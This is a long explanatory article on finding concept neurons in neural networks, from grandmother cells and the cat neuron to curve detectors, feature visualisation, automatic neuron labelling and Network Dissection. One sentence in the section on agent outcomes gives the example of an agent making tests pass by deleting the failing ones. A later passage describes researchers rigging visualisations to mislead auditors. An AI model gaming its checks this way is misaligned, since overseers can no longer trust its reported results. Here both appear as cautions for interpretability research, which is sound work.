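# Probing neural networks for concept neurons: from cat and dog detectors in image classifiers to representations of task outcomes

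## What a concept neuron is

A concept neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network whose activity tracks something a person can name, such as a cat, a face, a curve or a texture. These units form during training without anyone programming them, and researchers find them by feeding the network inputs and recording how its units respond. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Much of the early research was on networks that process images. Researchers now use the same methods on agents to look for internal signs of an agent's goal or of whether it is succeeding.

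### Neurons, layers and filters

A neuron takes some numbers from the previous stage of the network, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The number that comes out is its activation. Training sets the weights. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a small example with three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron whose weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01:

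(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666

The fixed function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is 0.666. Two other neurons take the same inputs but have different weights. Their sums are 1.574 and −3.018, so their activations are 1.574 and 0. The three neurons form a layer, and the list (0.67, 1.57, 0) is the layer's activation on this input. The next layer takes this list as its input.

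Image networks mostly use filters, which are small sets of weights applied at every position of the image. Suppose the three inputs above are the brightnesses of neighbouring pixels, and two more pixels extend the row to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1. The course notes in Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks* use a filter with the weights 1, 0 and −1. On the first three pixels it gives 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, one step along it gives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and at the last position it gives 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. After the ReLU, the results are 0, 0.3 and 0.5. These form the filter's activation map, which is high wherever the row passes from bright to dark. Real filters are two-dimensional and cover all three colour channels, so a 5-by-5 filter on a colour image has 75 weights.

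Because the same filter is applied at every position, researchers use "neuron" in two ways. Some call each position in the map a neuron and the whole map a channel. Others count the filter and its whole map as one neuron, which is the more common usage in work on concept neurons.

A concept can also be represented by a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. For example, applying the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the activations above gives 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 1.57 = 1.66. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. To find a useful direction, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier or regression that uses the activations to predict a chosen fact, such as whether a passage of text is in German.

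### Grandmother cells

The idea that one cell might stand for one thing comes from neuroscience, where it started as a joke. In a 1969 lecture at MIT, Jerome Lettvin told students a story about a Russian surgeon who treats the hero of Philip Roth's *Portnoy's Complaint* by removing the brain cells that encode his mother, and then moves on to "grandmother cells". *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the term from that lecture to serious use in the 1970s. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had meanwhile proposed a similar idea seriously, under the name "gnostic units". The opposing view is that the brain represents a grandmother by a pattern of activity across many cells, each of which also takes part in other patterns.

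The best-known evidence comes from people with epilepsy. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from electrodes that surgeons had implanted in eight patients to locate their seizures. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. Within hours, they showed three to eight different views of each person or thing that had set off a response. They recorded 993 units, which were either single cells or small clusters that the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture and 51 responded to different views of the same person or thing. One unit in the hippocampus responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to practically none of the other 80 pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle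 Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, which share no obvious visual feature. A third responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues found that eight of their 51 units responded to two different individuals or objects, and they did not conclude that each concept has its own cell. They also argued statistically that if half an hour and about ninety pictures are enough to find something a cell responds to, the cell probably responds to other things outside that set. The same argument applies to artificial networks. The review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* cites estimates that fewer than a million of the region's roughly one billion neurons help represent a given concept, and that each neuron helps represent 50 to 150 concepts. It treats both figures as upper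 bounds.

Neuroscientists still disagree about what these cells track. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found that 314 of 1,415 units responded to exactly one picture. Only 86 of those also responded to the written name, and they reserve the term "concept cell" for these 86. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, propose that such neurons respond to a region in a space of visual features, so similar-looking objects activate the same cell. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reject a similar proposal about faces. They object that the study behind it showed each picture only once and used a response threshold of only two standard deviations above baseline,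 compared with five in the 2005 study. They also describe a cell that fired in response to both Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who look nothing alike but both appeared in *Rocky* films.

Much of this is easier in an artificial network, because researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, and can delete a neuron to see what changes.

### The cat neuron

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) looked for grandmother neurons in an artificial neural network. They tested whether a network could develop a face detector without labels showing which images contained faces. They trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines, using one 200-by-200-pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos.

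The network was a sparse autoencoder with three stages. Each stage filtered its input, pooled neighbouring results so that small shifts in the image mattered less, and evened out local contrast. The network did not share weights across positions, so each neuron read its own part of the image with its own weights. The training objective, which did not refer to faces or cats, summed two terms over the stages. One measured how badly each stage reconstructed its input from its activations. The other penalised activity in small pools of neurons, which pushed the network to represent an image with few active pools.

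After training the network, Le and colleagues searched for a face neuron using 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest showed random objects. For every neuron, they found the lowest and highest activation on these images and placed 20 equally spaced thresholds in between. They then measured how accurately each threshold classified the images, labeling an image "face" if the neuron's activation exceeded it. A neuron's score was its accuracy at its best threshold. The best neuron scored 81.7%, while answering "no face" for every image would score 64.8%.

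They repeated the procedure with 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images, so always answering "no" would still score 64.8%. The best cat neuron scored 74.8%, or 74.6% in one of the paper's tables. Announcing the work that June, Google's researchers wrote that "to our amusement" one artificial neuron had learned to respond strongly to cats, according to Inquirer Technology's *Google teaching computers to mimic human brain* (2012). Andrew Ng, one of the group, told reporters that matching the network's parameters to synapses was "a loose and frankly awful analogy", according to the Deccan Herald.

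A score ten points above a constant "no" could come from several places, and the controls help to sort them out.

| Detector | Faces | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| "No" every time | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron, same network with random weights | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| Best linear filter out of 100,000 | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron in the trained network | 81.7% | 74.8% |
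| Best neuron after retraining without faces | 72.5% | no such test |

The random-weights control matters because Le and colleagues chose the best neuron and its threshold using the same images they used to report the score. With enough neurons to choose from, one will look like a cat detector by chance. The same search in an untrained network gained only 1.2 points on cats, so chance probably explains little of the result.

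The linear filters are a harder baseline to beat. Each was a patch cut from a training image, and its activation was the pixel-by-pixel similarity between that patch and the test image. For faces, the best filter scored 74.0%, so it achieved more than half of the face neuron's advantage over always answering "no" without any training. For cats, the best filter scored only 67.8% (67.2% in the paper's running text). There is therefore stronger evidence that the cat neuron detected more than a rough outline, even though it scored lower than the face neuron.

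For the last control, Le and colleagues used a standard face detector to remove every training frame in which it found a face, then trained the network again. The best face neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, below the template's. The neuron therefore depended on the faces in the training data, even though the same detector had found a face in under 3% of randomly sampled patches.

Even so, 74.8% is modest, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish missed cats from false alarms. A neuron that detected about 2,800 of the 10,000 cats and had no false alarms would score 74.8%. So would a neuron that detected every cat but also fired on about 7,200 of the other images. Telling these neurons apart requires separate hit and false alarm rates.

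### Three claims about a neuron

"The network has a cat neuron" can mean three things, some stronger than others. The weakest is a correlation, meaning that the neuron's activation tends to be higher when the image contains a cat. Le and colleagues gave strong evidence of this correlation.

A stronger claim is that the concept can be read from the network, meaning that someone with only the activations could tell whether a new image contains a cat. The cat neuron partly supports this claim, and a probe on the whole layer might do better. But a successful reading doesn't show that the network uses the concept, because information in the pixels may remain in the activations even if the network doesn't use it. The 74% template detected faces directly from the pixels, without a trained network. A reading may also pick up a different concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and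 the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives the example of someone looking for a "basketball" direction with images in which basketballs are the only orange objects. The direction they find may well represent "orange".

The strongest claim is that the network uses the neuron as a sign of the concept. Freiesleben's definition of representation requires this. Under that definition, a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept and removing or altering it eliminates or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. The usual test is ablation, which means setting the neuron's activation to zero and measuring what the network then does worse.

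Le and colleagues report no such test. They added classifiers on top of a network pretrained in the same way, on YouTube and ImageNet images, then trained the whole network to sort images into about 22,000 categories. It classified 15.8% of images correctly, compared with 13.6% for the same network without the unsupervised training and 9.3% for the best earlier system. The features learned without labels clearly helped as a group, but nobody measured how much the cat neuron contributed, and the further training also changed the lower layers.

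Freiesleben doubts that networks represent human concepts in single neurons, though he accepts that they probably learn some human concepts. His criterion seems right for the word "use", but it is strict when applied to individual neurons. If twenty neurons detect cats together, removing any one of them may have almost no effect, even though the network depends on all twenty.

### From cats to outcomes

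An image classifier gives one answer per image, whereas an agent acts repeatedly until its task ends. At each step it receives an observation and takes an action, which partly determines the next observation. A program that plays a video game is an agent, and so is a language model that edits files and runs tests until some software works. The policy is the part of the agent that maps observations to actions. Reward is a number that scores what happens, typically during training, such as 1 when a certain door opens and 0 at every other step. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. If the agent opens the door in eight out of ten attempts that start from a given corridor, the corridor's value is 0.8. Value depends on the policy, so the same corridor has a lower value under a policy that opens the door less often. An outcome is the state of the task that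 the agent's actions bring about or fail to bring about, such as the door being open or the tests passing. Reward and outcome can disagree, for instance when a faulty sensor triggers a reward while the door is closed.

Looking for "task completed" inside an agent differs from looking for "cat" in an image classifier because a cat is visible in the image. People who look at the image will mostly agree on the label, which does not depend on what the network computes. Whether a task is complete depends on what the task was, and one observation may not be enough to tell. For example, tests can pass because the code works or because the agent deleted the ones that failed. Halfway through a run, the outcome does not exist yet, so a probe can only predict it.

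The same few words can also refer to several different variables. "The door is open", "the agent is trying to open the door", "the agent expects to open it" and "the door will in fact open" can each be true while the others are false. An agent stuck in front of a locked door might have a strong internal signal for the goal and a very weak one for success. A neuron found by comparing successful runs with failed ones could represent any of these variables.

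The neuron could also track a feature of the task that correlates with success. Agents succeed more often on easy tasks, so a neuron that responds to short corridors will be more active before successes and will look like a success detector. Le and colleagues could draw their cat-free images at random from a large public collection, but no ready collection exists of failed runs that match the successful ones in everything except the outcome.

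## Finding what a neuron responds to

Le and colleagues started with two concepts, faces and cats, and searched a network for neurons that matched them. Researchers often start instead with a neuron and don't know what it responds to, so they need a hypothesis before they can measure anything.

The most detailed work of this kind is on InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers built to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many breeds of dog. A group at OpenAI later studied its neurons by hand. Chris Olah, a member of the group, estimated in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that they understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". The group spent the most time on ten neurons in an early layer. These neurons seemed to detect curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report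 in *Curve Detectors* that they expected this work to take a week, but it took months. They did most of their manual work on one neuron, unit 379 of layer 3b.

### Strong, middling and weak activations

The obvious first step is to run a large set of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. For unit 379, many of these images show clocks. Someone who saw only these images could reasonably call the unit a clock detector.

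Cammarata and colleagues then sampled images from the full range of activations, including the negative sums that the ReLU turns into zero. The strongest activations came from clean curves in one orientation. Weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Sums near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative sums came from curves facing more than 45 degrees away from the best orientation. A clock detector would be unlikely to respond more negatively to those curves than to straight lines, because the curves look at least as much like a clock.

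Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 of the images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. The groups separated well by activation, but many images that activated the neuron weakly had no curve that Cammarata could see. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and far more often weakly than strongly.

Whether that matters depends on how one counts activations. An activation of 1,000 that occurs once in a thousand images adds as much to the neuron's average output as an activation of 10 that occurs once in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of unit 379, which leaves 45% to explain.

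Cammarata and colleagues explained much of the remainder as faint curves that the hand-labelling missed. They checked this with attribution, which divides a neuron's sum among its inputs. In the small example from Feucht and Bau, the sum of 0.666 consisted of 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, so the third input contributed nearly all of it. The same arithmetic shows which neurons in the previous layer made unit 379 fire on a given image, and Cammarata and colleagues turned the result into a picture. The picture showed a curve for the clocks and for many of the doubtful images. However, the check is not fully independent, because many of the inputs to unit 379 are early curve detectors, and a picture of their contributions will tend to look curved.

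### Feature visualisation

Photographs have a general weakness as evidence, which is that things occur together in them. Clocks have round rims, but they also have hands and numerals. Feature visualisation avoids this by building an image from nothing. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, treat it as an optimisation problem:

maximise a(x) − λR(x)

Here x is the image, a(x) is the neuron's activation on it, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The process starts from random noise. At each step, a computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the score, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps per image.

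Without the penalty, the result is mostly high-frequency noise that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't look like anything in a photograph. To suppress this noise, researchers can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, although this also removes real edges. They can also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after small movements build up. A third option is to restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the second network.

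One image can also show just one of several things that activate the neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimised several images at once, with a penalty for similarity between them. For one neuron in layer 4a, the single visualisation had eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse versions had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, but all of them had the texture of fur. This matched the photographs that activated the neuron, one of which showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog's coat.

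When Cammarata and colleagues applied the same technique to the curve neurons, they got only curves. They took this as strong evidence that the neurons have no second, equally strong trigger.

### Visualisations that mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a neuron's visualisation can be very different from what the neuron responds to in photographs. They connected a new neuron to two neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, one that responds to feathers and one that responds to donuts. A small classifier, which told photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy, switched the new neuron between the two inputs. On photographs the new neuron behaved like the feather neuron, but its visualisation showed a donut. When they manipulated every visualisation in the layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1%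 to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, they used a different method to give all 512 neurons in one layer nearly the same visualisation, with no change in accuracy.

Someone has to build such a circuit deliberately, so it mostly concerns auditors inspecting someone else's network. Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1, and that result matters more widely. They generated a visualisation of the last-layer neuron for each class, fed it back into the network, and compared the activations in every earlier layer with those from photographs of that class. They scaled the comparison so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The network therefore processes a synthetic cat largely differently from a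 photographed one, even though both activate the cat neuron.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well visualisations can predict a neuron's response to a new image. Suppose a neuron's activation runs from 0 to 10, and visualisation has supplied an image for each extreme. The safest guess for a new photograph is 5, which can be wrong by 5. For neural networks in general, no way of using the two images guarantees a smaller error. This is a worst-case result, and real neurons may be much more predictable, but anyone who relies on a visualisation is assuming that they are.

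This criticism applies only partly to the 2020 work. Cammarata and colleagues had already warned that a neuron might behave quite differently at ordinary activations, so they sampled the photographs carefully. But they also held that feature visualisation helps to establish that curves cause the neuron to fire. It does show this for the synthetic image, where optimisation put everything there to raise the activation, but it does not show that the same feature raises the activation in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside real images, although they note that people can manipulate real images too.

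### Tuning curves

A stronger check, taken from neuroscience, is to vary one property of a stimulus in steps and plot the neuron's response as a tuning curve. Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that activated the curve neurons. Each neuron's activation peaked at one orientation and fell on either side of it, and as it fell, the activation of another neuron in the family rose. We would expect this pattern if all ten neurons detect the same shape at different angles, but not if they detect clocks, since a clock's rim looks the same at every angle.

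The plot also showed that the ten neurons covered some angles poorly. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports more curve detectors in the gaps. A search of individual neurons had missed them because they exist only as combinations of neurons.

Photographs are not labelled with the radius of each curve, so Cammarata and colleagues also tested the neuron on curves they drew themselves. Simple arcs raised its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. Sharp corners activated the neuron when one of their sides lined up with the curve it detects, and rounding the corner raised the activation further. Straight edges at the right angle partly activated it, which makes sense if a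 straight line is treated as a curve with an infinite radius.

The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is a fair description of unit 379, but the unit's exact activation on a particular image is a poor measure of how curved the image is.

Tuning curves can mislead as well. Unit 406 in layer 4a looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other orientations. The photographs show the tops of cups and pans viewed at an angle, which accounts for the extra responses. Cammarata and colleagues describe the unit as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions, and they admit that the choice between "curve" and "cup" is partly a matter of judgement.

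### Boundaries, fur and dog heads

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give seven kinds of evidence for the curve detectors and argue that the same kinds work for other neurons. Four are described above: visualisations, photographs, drawn stimuli and rotation. The other three come from the weights that connect a neuron to its neighbours.

Researchers applied these tests to some neurons that nobody had predicted. High-low frequency detectors fire when one side of their patch of the image has fine detail and the other side is smooth. This combination is common at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that diverse visualisations of these neurons varied in other ways but always kept the contrast between fine and smooth. In the next layer, boundary detectors combine this cue with changes in colour and other signs that one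 object ends and another begins. They mostly ignore the direction of the change. Other neurons in that layer detect fur that parts in a particular direction.

Deeper in the network, hypotheses are harder to test. The photographs that most activate unit 409 in layer 4b show dogs' heads, but Olah points out that the neuron could be responding only to snouts, or to a kind of fur that grows only on heads. The visualisation counts against both, because it contains eyes, a snout and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues call a visualisation and photographs together "already quite a strong argument" for a dog-head detector. That looks too generous given the results of Geirhos and colleagues. The evidence for the curve detectors includes hand-labelled images, rotation tests and drawn stimuli, none of which depends on optimising an image. Olah and colleagues suggest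 testing for dog heads in a similar way, by rendering a three-dimensional model from many angles. The wiring that builds the detector from earlier parts is further evidence.

### Automatic labels

Spending months on ten neurons is impractical when networks have millions, so researchers have tried to automate the naming. The earliest methods chose a label from a fixed list. Network Dissection, for example, compares the regions where a neuron is active with regions that people have outlined and named. Its best match for unit 372 in layer 3b was "cat", but the neuron appears to detect whiskers that point left. The label is related, but it would lead someone to expect the neuron to respond to a cat seen from behind.

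*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for outlined regions. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for text, and training makes the two lists similar when the text fits the image. CLIP-Dissect takes the network under study, a set of unlabelled images, and a list of possible labels, such as the 20,000 most common English words. It then works in three steps.

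1. CLIP scores every image against every label.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the method records the neuron's average activation on each.
3. A similarity function compares the neuron's activations with the scores for each label, and the neuron gets the label with the highest similarity.

The similarity function matters a great deal. The version that worked best rewards labels that fit all of the neuron's top images, but it marks down labels that would fit the top images of most other neurons too. Suppose a neuron has just two top images, and CLIP gives these (invented) probabilities:

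| | "animal" | "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Second image | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Both images (product) | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Average product across the layer's neurons | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Ratio | 3 | 12 |

"Animal" fits the two images better, but it also fits many other neurons' images fairly well, so "cat" gets the higher score. The full method uses the top 100 images, gives slightly less weight to lower-ranked ones, and compares logarithms instead of ratios.

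To check the labels, Oikarinen and Weng used neurons in the last layer of a ResNet-50, where each neuron's correct label is the name of its class. With the 1,000 class names as the candidate labels, the method labelled 95% of the neurons correctly. With a simpler similarity function, the cosine between the two sets of scores, it labelled 15.9% correctly. Hidden neurons have no known correct label, so Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions for a sample of 500 and rated 65.5% of them a good match.

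These results depend heavily on the inputs. Accuracy fell from 95% to 46.2% when Oikarinen and Weng replaced ImageNet photographs with CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. CIFAR-100 has no dogs, but the method still correctly named 46 of 118 neurons for dog breeds, because CLIP can detect that some non-dog images are slightly more like a given breed than others. The results also depend on the vocabulary. Labels scored 0.42 for closeness in meaning to the true class name with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 when the list was the class names themselves. For a hidden neuron, nobody knows in advance which list contains the right word.

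CLIP-Dissect also looks only at a neuron's top images and ignores where in the image the neuron was active. It can therefore make the clock mistake, and Oikarinen and Weng report that it sometimes gives neurons for simple features labels that are too high-level. To account for location, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, crop each top image to the part that drove the neuron and average CLIP's numbers for the crops. An engineer can then search a whole network for neurons that match a phrase. A neuron that matches no phrase well enough is left unlabeled, which seems better than giving it a wrong label.

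### Language models as describers

A language model can write a description of what a neuron responds to instead of picking one from a list. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces this approach for text to Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI. In 2023, they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL, from the passages that activated each one most. Later systems divide the work. In *NeuronScope* (2026), one language model writes a description from passages with the activating words marked, and another splits the description into separate conditions. Splitting the description suits polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

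The bigger change for image networks is that the describer can run experiments. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes MAIA, an agent built on a language model that can look at a neuron's top images, generate new ones and edit existing ones before describing the neuron. In principle, it can run the kind of test Cammarata ran with drawn curves.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. A small language model takes the labels tried so far, with their scores, and generates a new one. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model generates a broader label that covers the top three, and *LINE* selects the label with the highest score. For one neuron, the loop started from labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". On average,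 25% of the selected labels came from the language model and were not in the starting list.

Zaigrajew and colleagues scored the labels by the chance that a generated picture of the label activates the neuron more than a control image does. LINE averaged 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect 0.84. This test favours LINE because LINE chooses labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the neuron, and the test used the same image generator. With a different generator, LINE scored lower but stayed ahead. They also ran a test without generated images, correlating each neuron's activation with how well every image in a dataset matched the label. LINE again came first, but its correlation was only 0.047, against 0.041 for the runner-up and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. By that measure, even the best labels predict very little of a neuron's activation across ordinary images.

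The loop can also fail when none of the starting labels is related to the feature. For this reason, LINE never found a feature that people had identified as graduation clothing. Another check was to edit the labelled object out of photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train cut the matching neuron's activation to almost nothing, but in other cases the editing failed or left artefacts that made the result hard to interpret.

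Neuroscientists have now brought the method back to the study of the brain. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Tolias, Sanborn and Karantzas (2026) described neurons in the visual cortex of macaques in ordinary language, with one description of what activates each neuron and another of what suppresses it. They then generated images from the descriptions and tested them using network models that predict the neurons' responses. In V4, a mid-level visual area, images from the activating descriptions drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and images from the suppressing descriptions drove 97.6% below the 5th percentile. Random images reached these thresholds for only about 10% of neurons. Most descriptions of artificial neurons have faced easier tests than this one, which covers both ends of the response range but provides little information about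 the middle.

### Texture or shape

The neuron that looked like a dog-head detector but turned out to respond to fur is one example in a larger dispute over whether image classifiers mainly use texture. If they do, many supposed object detectors may be texture detectors that happen to fire on the right objects.

The best-known evidence is a 2018 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. They used software that repaints one image in the style of another to make 1,280 pictures in 16 categories whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a keyboard with the texture of an elephant. They defined shape bias as the number of times a classifier named the shape, divided by the number of times it named either the shape or the texture. People mostly chose the shape, while standard convolutional networks mostly chose the texture. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) recounts that training on images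 with scrambled textures increased the networks' shape bias and made them more robust to corrupted images.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the pictures were an unfair test because the texture filled the background as well as the object and carried over bits of shape and colour. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as eyes and wheels, it kept only 28%, while people kept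 76%. The researchers conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape.

That conclusion is probably too strong, because the manipulations are not equally severe. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the 80% of accuracy that survives smoothing may therefore depend on the remaining texture. The result for small parts is better supported, and it depends on training as well as design. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the finer shuffle.

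Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the original score. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers a network can choose from. When convolutional networks could give any of their usual answers to the conflicting pictures, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%. When they could choose only from the test's own categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Those averages give shape biases of 16% and 40% for the same networks and pictures. People also often disagreed about which texture a picture showed.

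Kim and colleagues built a replacement that tests the cues separately, with pictures that people recognise reliably. Convolutional networks identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The shapes and textures come from different categories, so the gap does not cleanly measure preference, but both figures are far too high for a network that uses only one cue. The strong claim that these classifiers use only texture no longer holds. Older networks do, however, rely on small parts and are easily disrupted when the parts are broken up. For a neuron like unit 409, that makes the snout a more serious rival explanation than the fur. Shuffling the pieces of a dog's head while recording the neuron would test this directly.

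## Measuring how well a neuron detects its concept

After proposing a label for a neuron, researchers measure how closely its activity follows that label across many images. Different measures can give very different results for the same neuron, and much of the disagreement over whether image networks contain "object detectors" comes from the choice of measure.

### Network Dissection

Network Dissection, the method that labelled a whisker neuron "cat", checks whether a neuron is active in the part of the image that shows its concept. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and ski resorts. For each neuron, the method works as follows.

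1. Run photographs from outside the training set through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 1% of all positions. The positions above it form the active region.
3. Use a second network, which has learned to outline things in photographs, to mark where each of 1,825 concepts appears. These include objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.
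4. For each concept, divide the area where the active region and the concept overlap by the area that either covers. This is the intersection over union (IoU).
5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and drop the match if the IoU is below 4%.

The original version used photographs in which people had outlined the concepts, and set the threshold at the top 0.5% of activations (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*). Zhou and colleagues found that moving the 4% cut-off changed how many detectors each network had, but not how the networks ranked.

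The method makes high scores almost impossible, so a cut-off of 4% is stricter than it sounds. The unit is active at only 1% of positions, so only a concept that covers exactly 1% of positions could score 1. If a concept covers 5% of positions, the IoU is at most 1/5, or 0.2, even when the unit's whole active region lies on the concept. If a concept covers 0.1% of positions, the IoU is at most 0.1, because most of the active region must fall outside the concept.

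If the unit's activity had nothing to do with the 5% concept, the two would overlap at 0.05% of positions, and the IoU would be even lower, at about 0.8%. At the 4% cut-off, about 23% of the active region lies on the concept, compared with 5% by chance. That is a real association, but more than three-quarters of the active region lies outside the concept. The method also picks the best of 1,825 concepts, which makes chance matches near the cut-off more likely.

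### The airplane unit

The last convolutional layer of the scene classifier has 512 units. Bau and colleagues found that these units matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, and that some concepts matched several units. The network developed units for objects even though its training labels named only scenes.

Unit 150 matched "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. Five training categories involve aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but their pictures don't always contain an airplane.

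An IoU of 9% is hard to interpret without knowing how much area the concept covers. If a unit is active at 1% of positions and airplanes also cover 1%, an IoU of 9% means that the unit covers about 17% of the airplane area and that about 17% of its active region lies on airplanes. If airplanes cover only 0.1% of positions, the same IoU means that the unit covers about 91% of the airplane area, but about 91% of its active region lies elsewhere.

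Bau and colleagues therefore also tested unit 150 on whole images from ImageNet, which has two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane". They classified an image as an airplane if the unit's highest activation anywhere in it exceeded 23.4. This gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of airplane images above the threshold and the share of other images below it, so always answering "no" scores 50%. (The cat neuron's score was ordinary accuracy, so the two percentages are not comparable.)

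The ImageNet result shows that the association holds outside scene photographs, but a unit that responded to runways or open sky might also score fairly well on that test. The IoU makes this explanation less likely because it depends on where in the image the unit fires.

### The Monarch unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argued that units like this are not detectors at all. They mainly studied AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, using the 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. They compared several measures, four of which matter most here:

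- Precision is the share of images above a threshold that show the concept.
- The hit rate, or recall, is the share of images showing the concept that are above the threshold.
- The false-positive rate is the share of all other images that are above the threshold.
- Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 0 for a unit that fires at random and 1 for a perfect detector.

Unit 1199 in layer fc6 looks like a detector for Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show Monarchs. That is a precision of 98%, well above the 75% that an influential 2015 study required. But the collection contains 1,241 Monarchs, so an activation threshold that selects only those 60 images has a hit rate of just 5%. The unit's activation is zero for 72 of the Monarch photographs.

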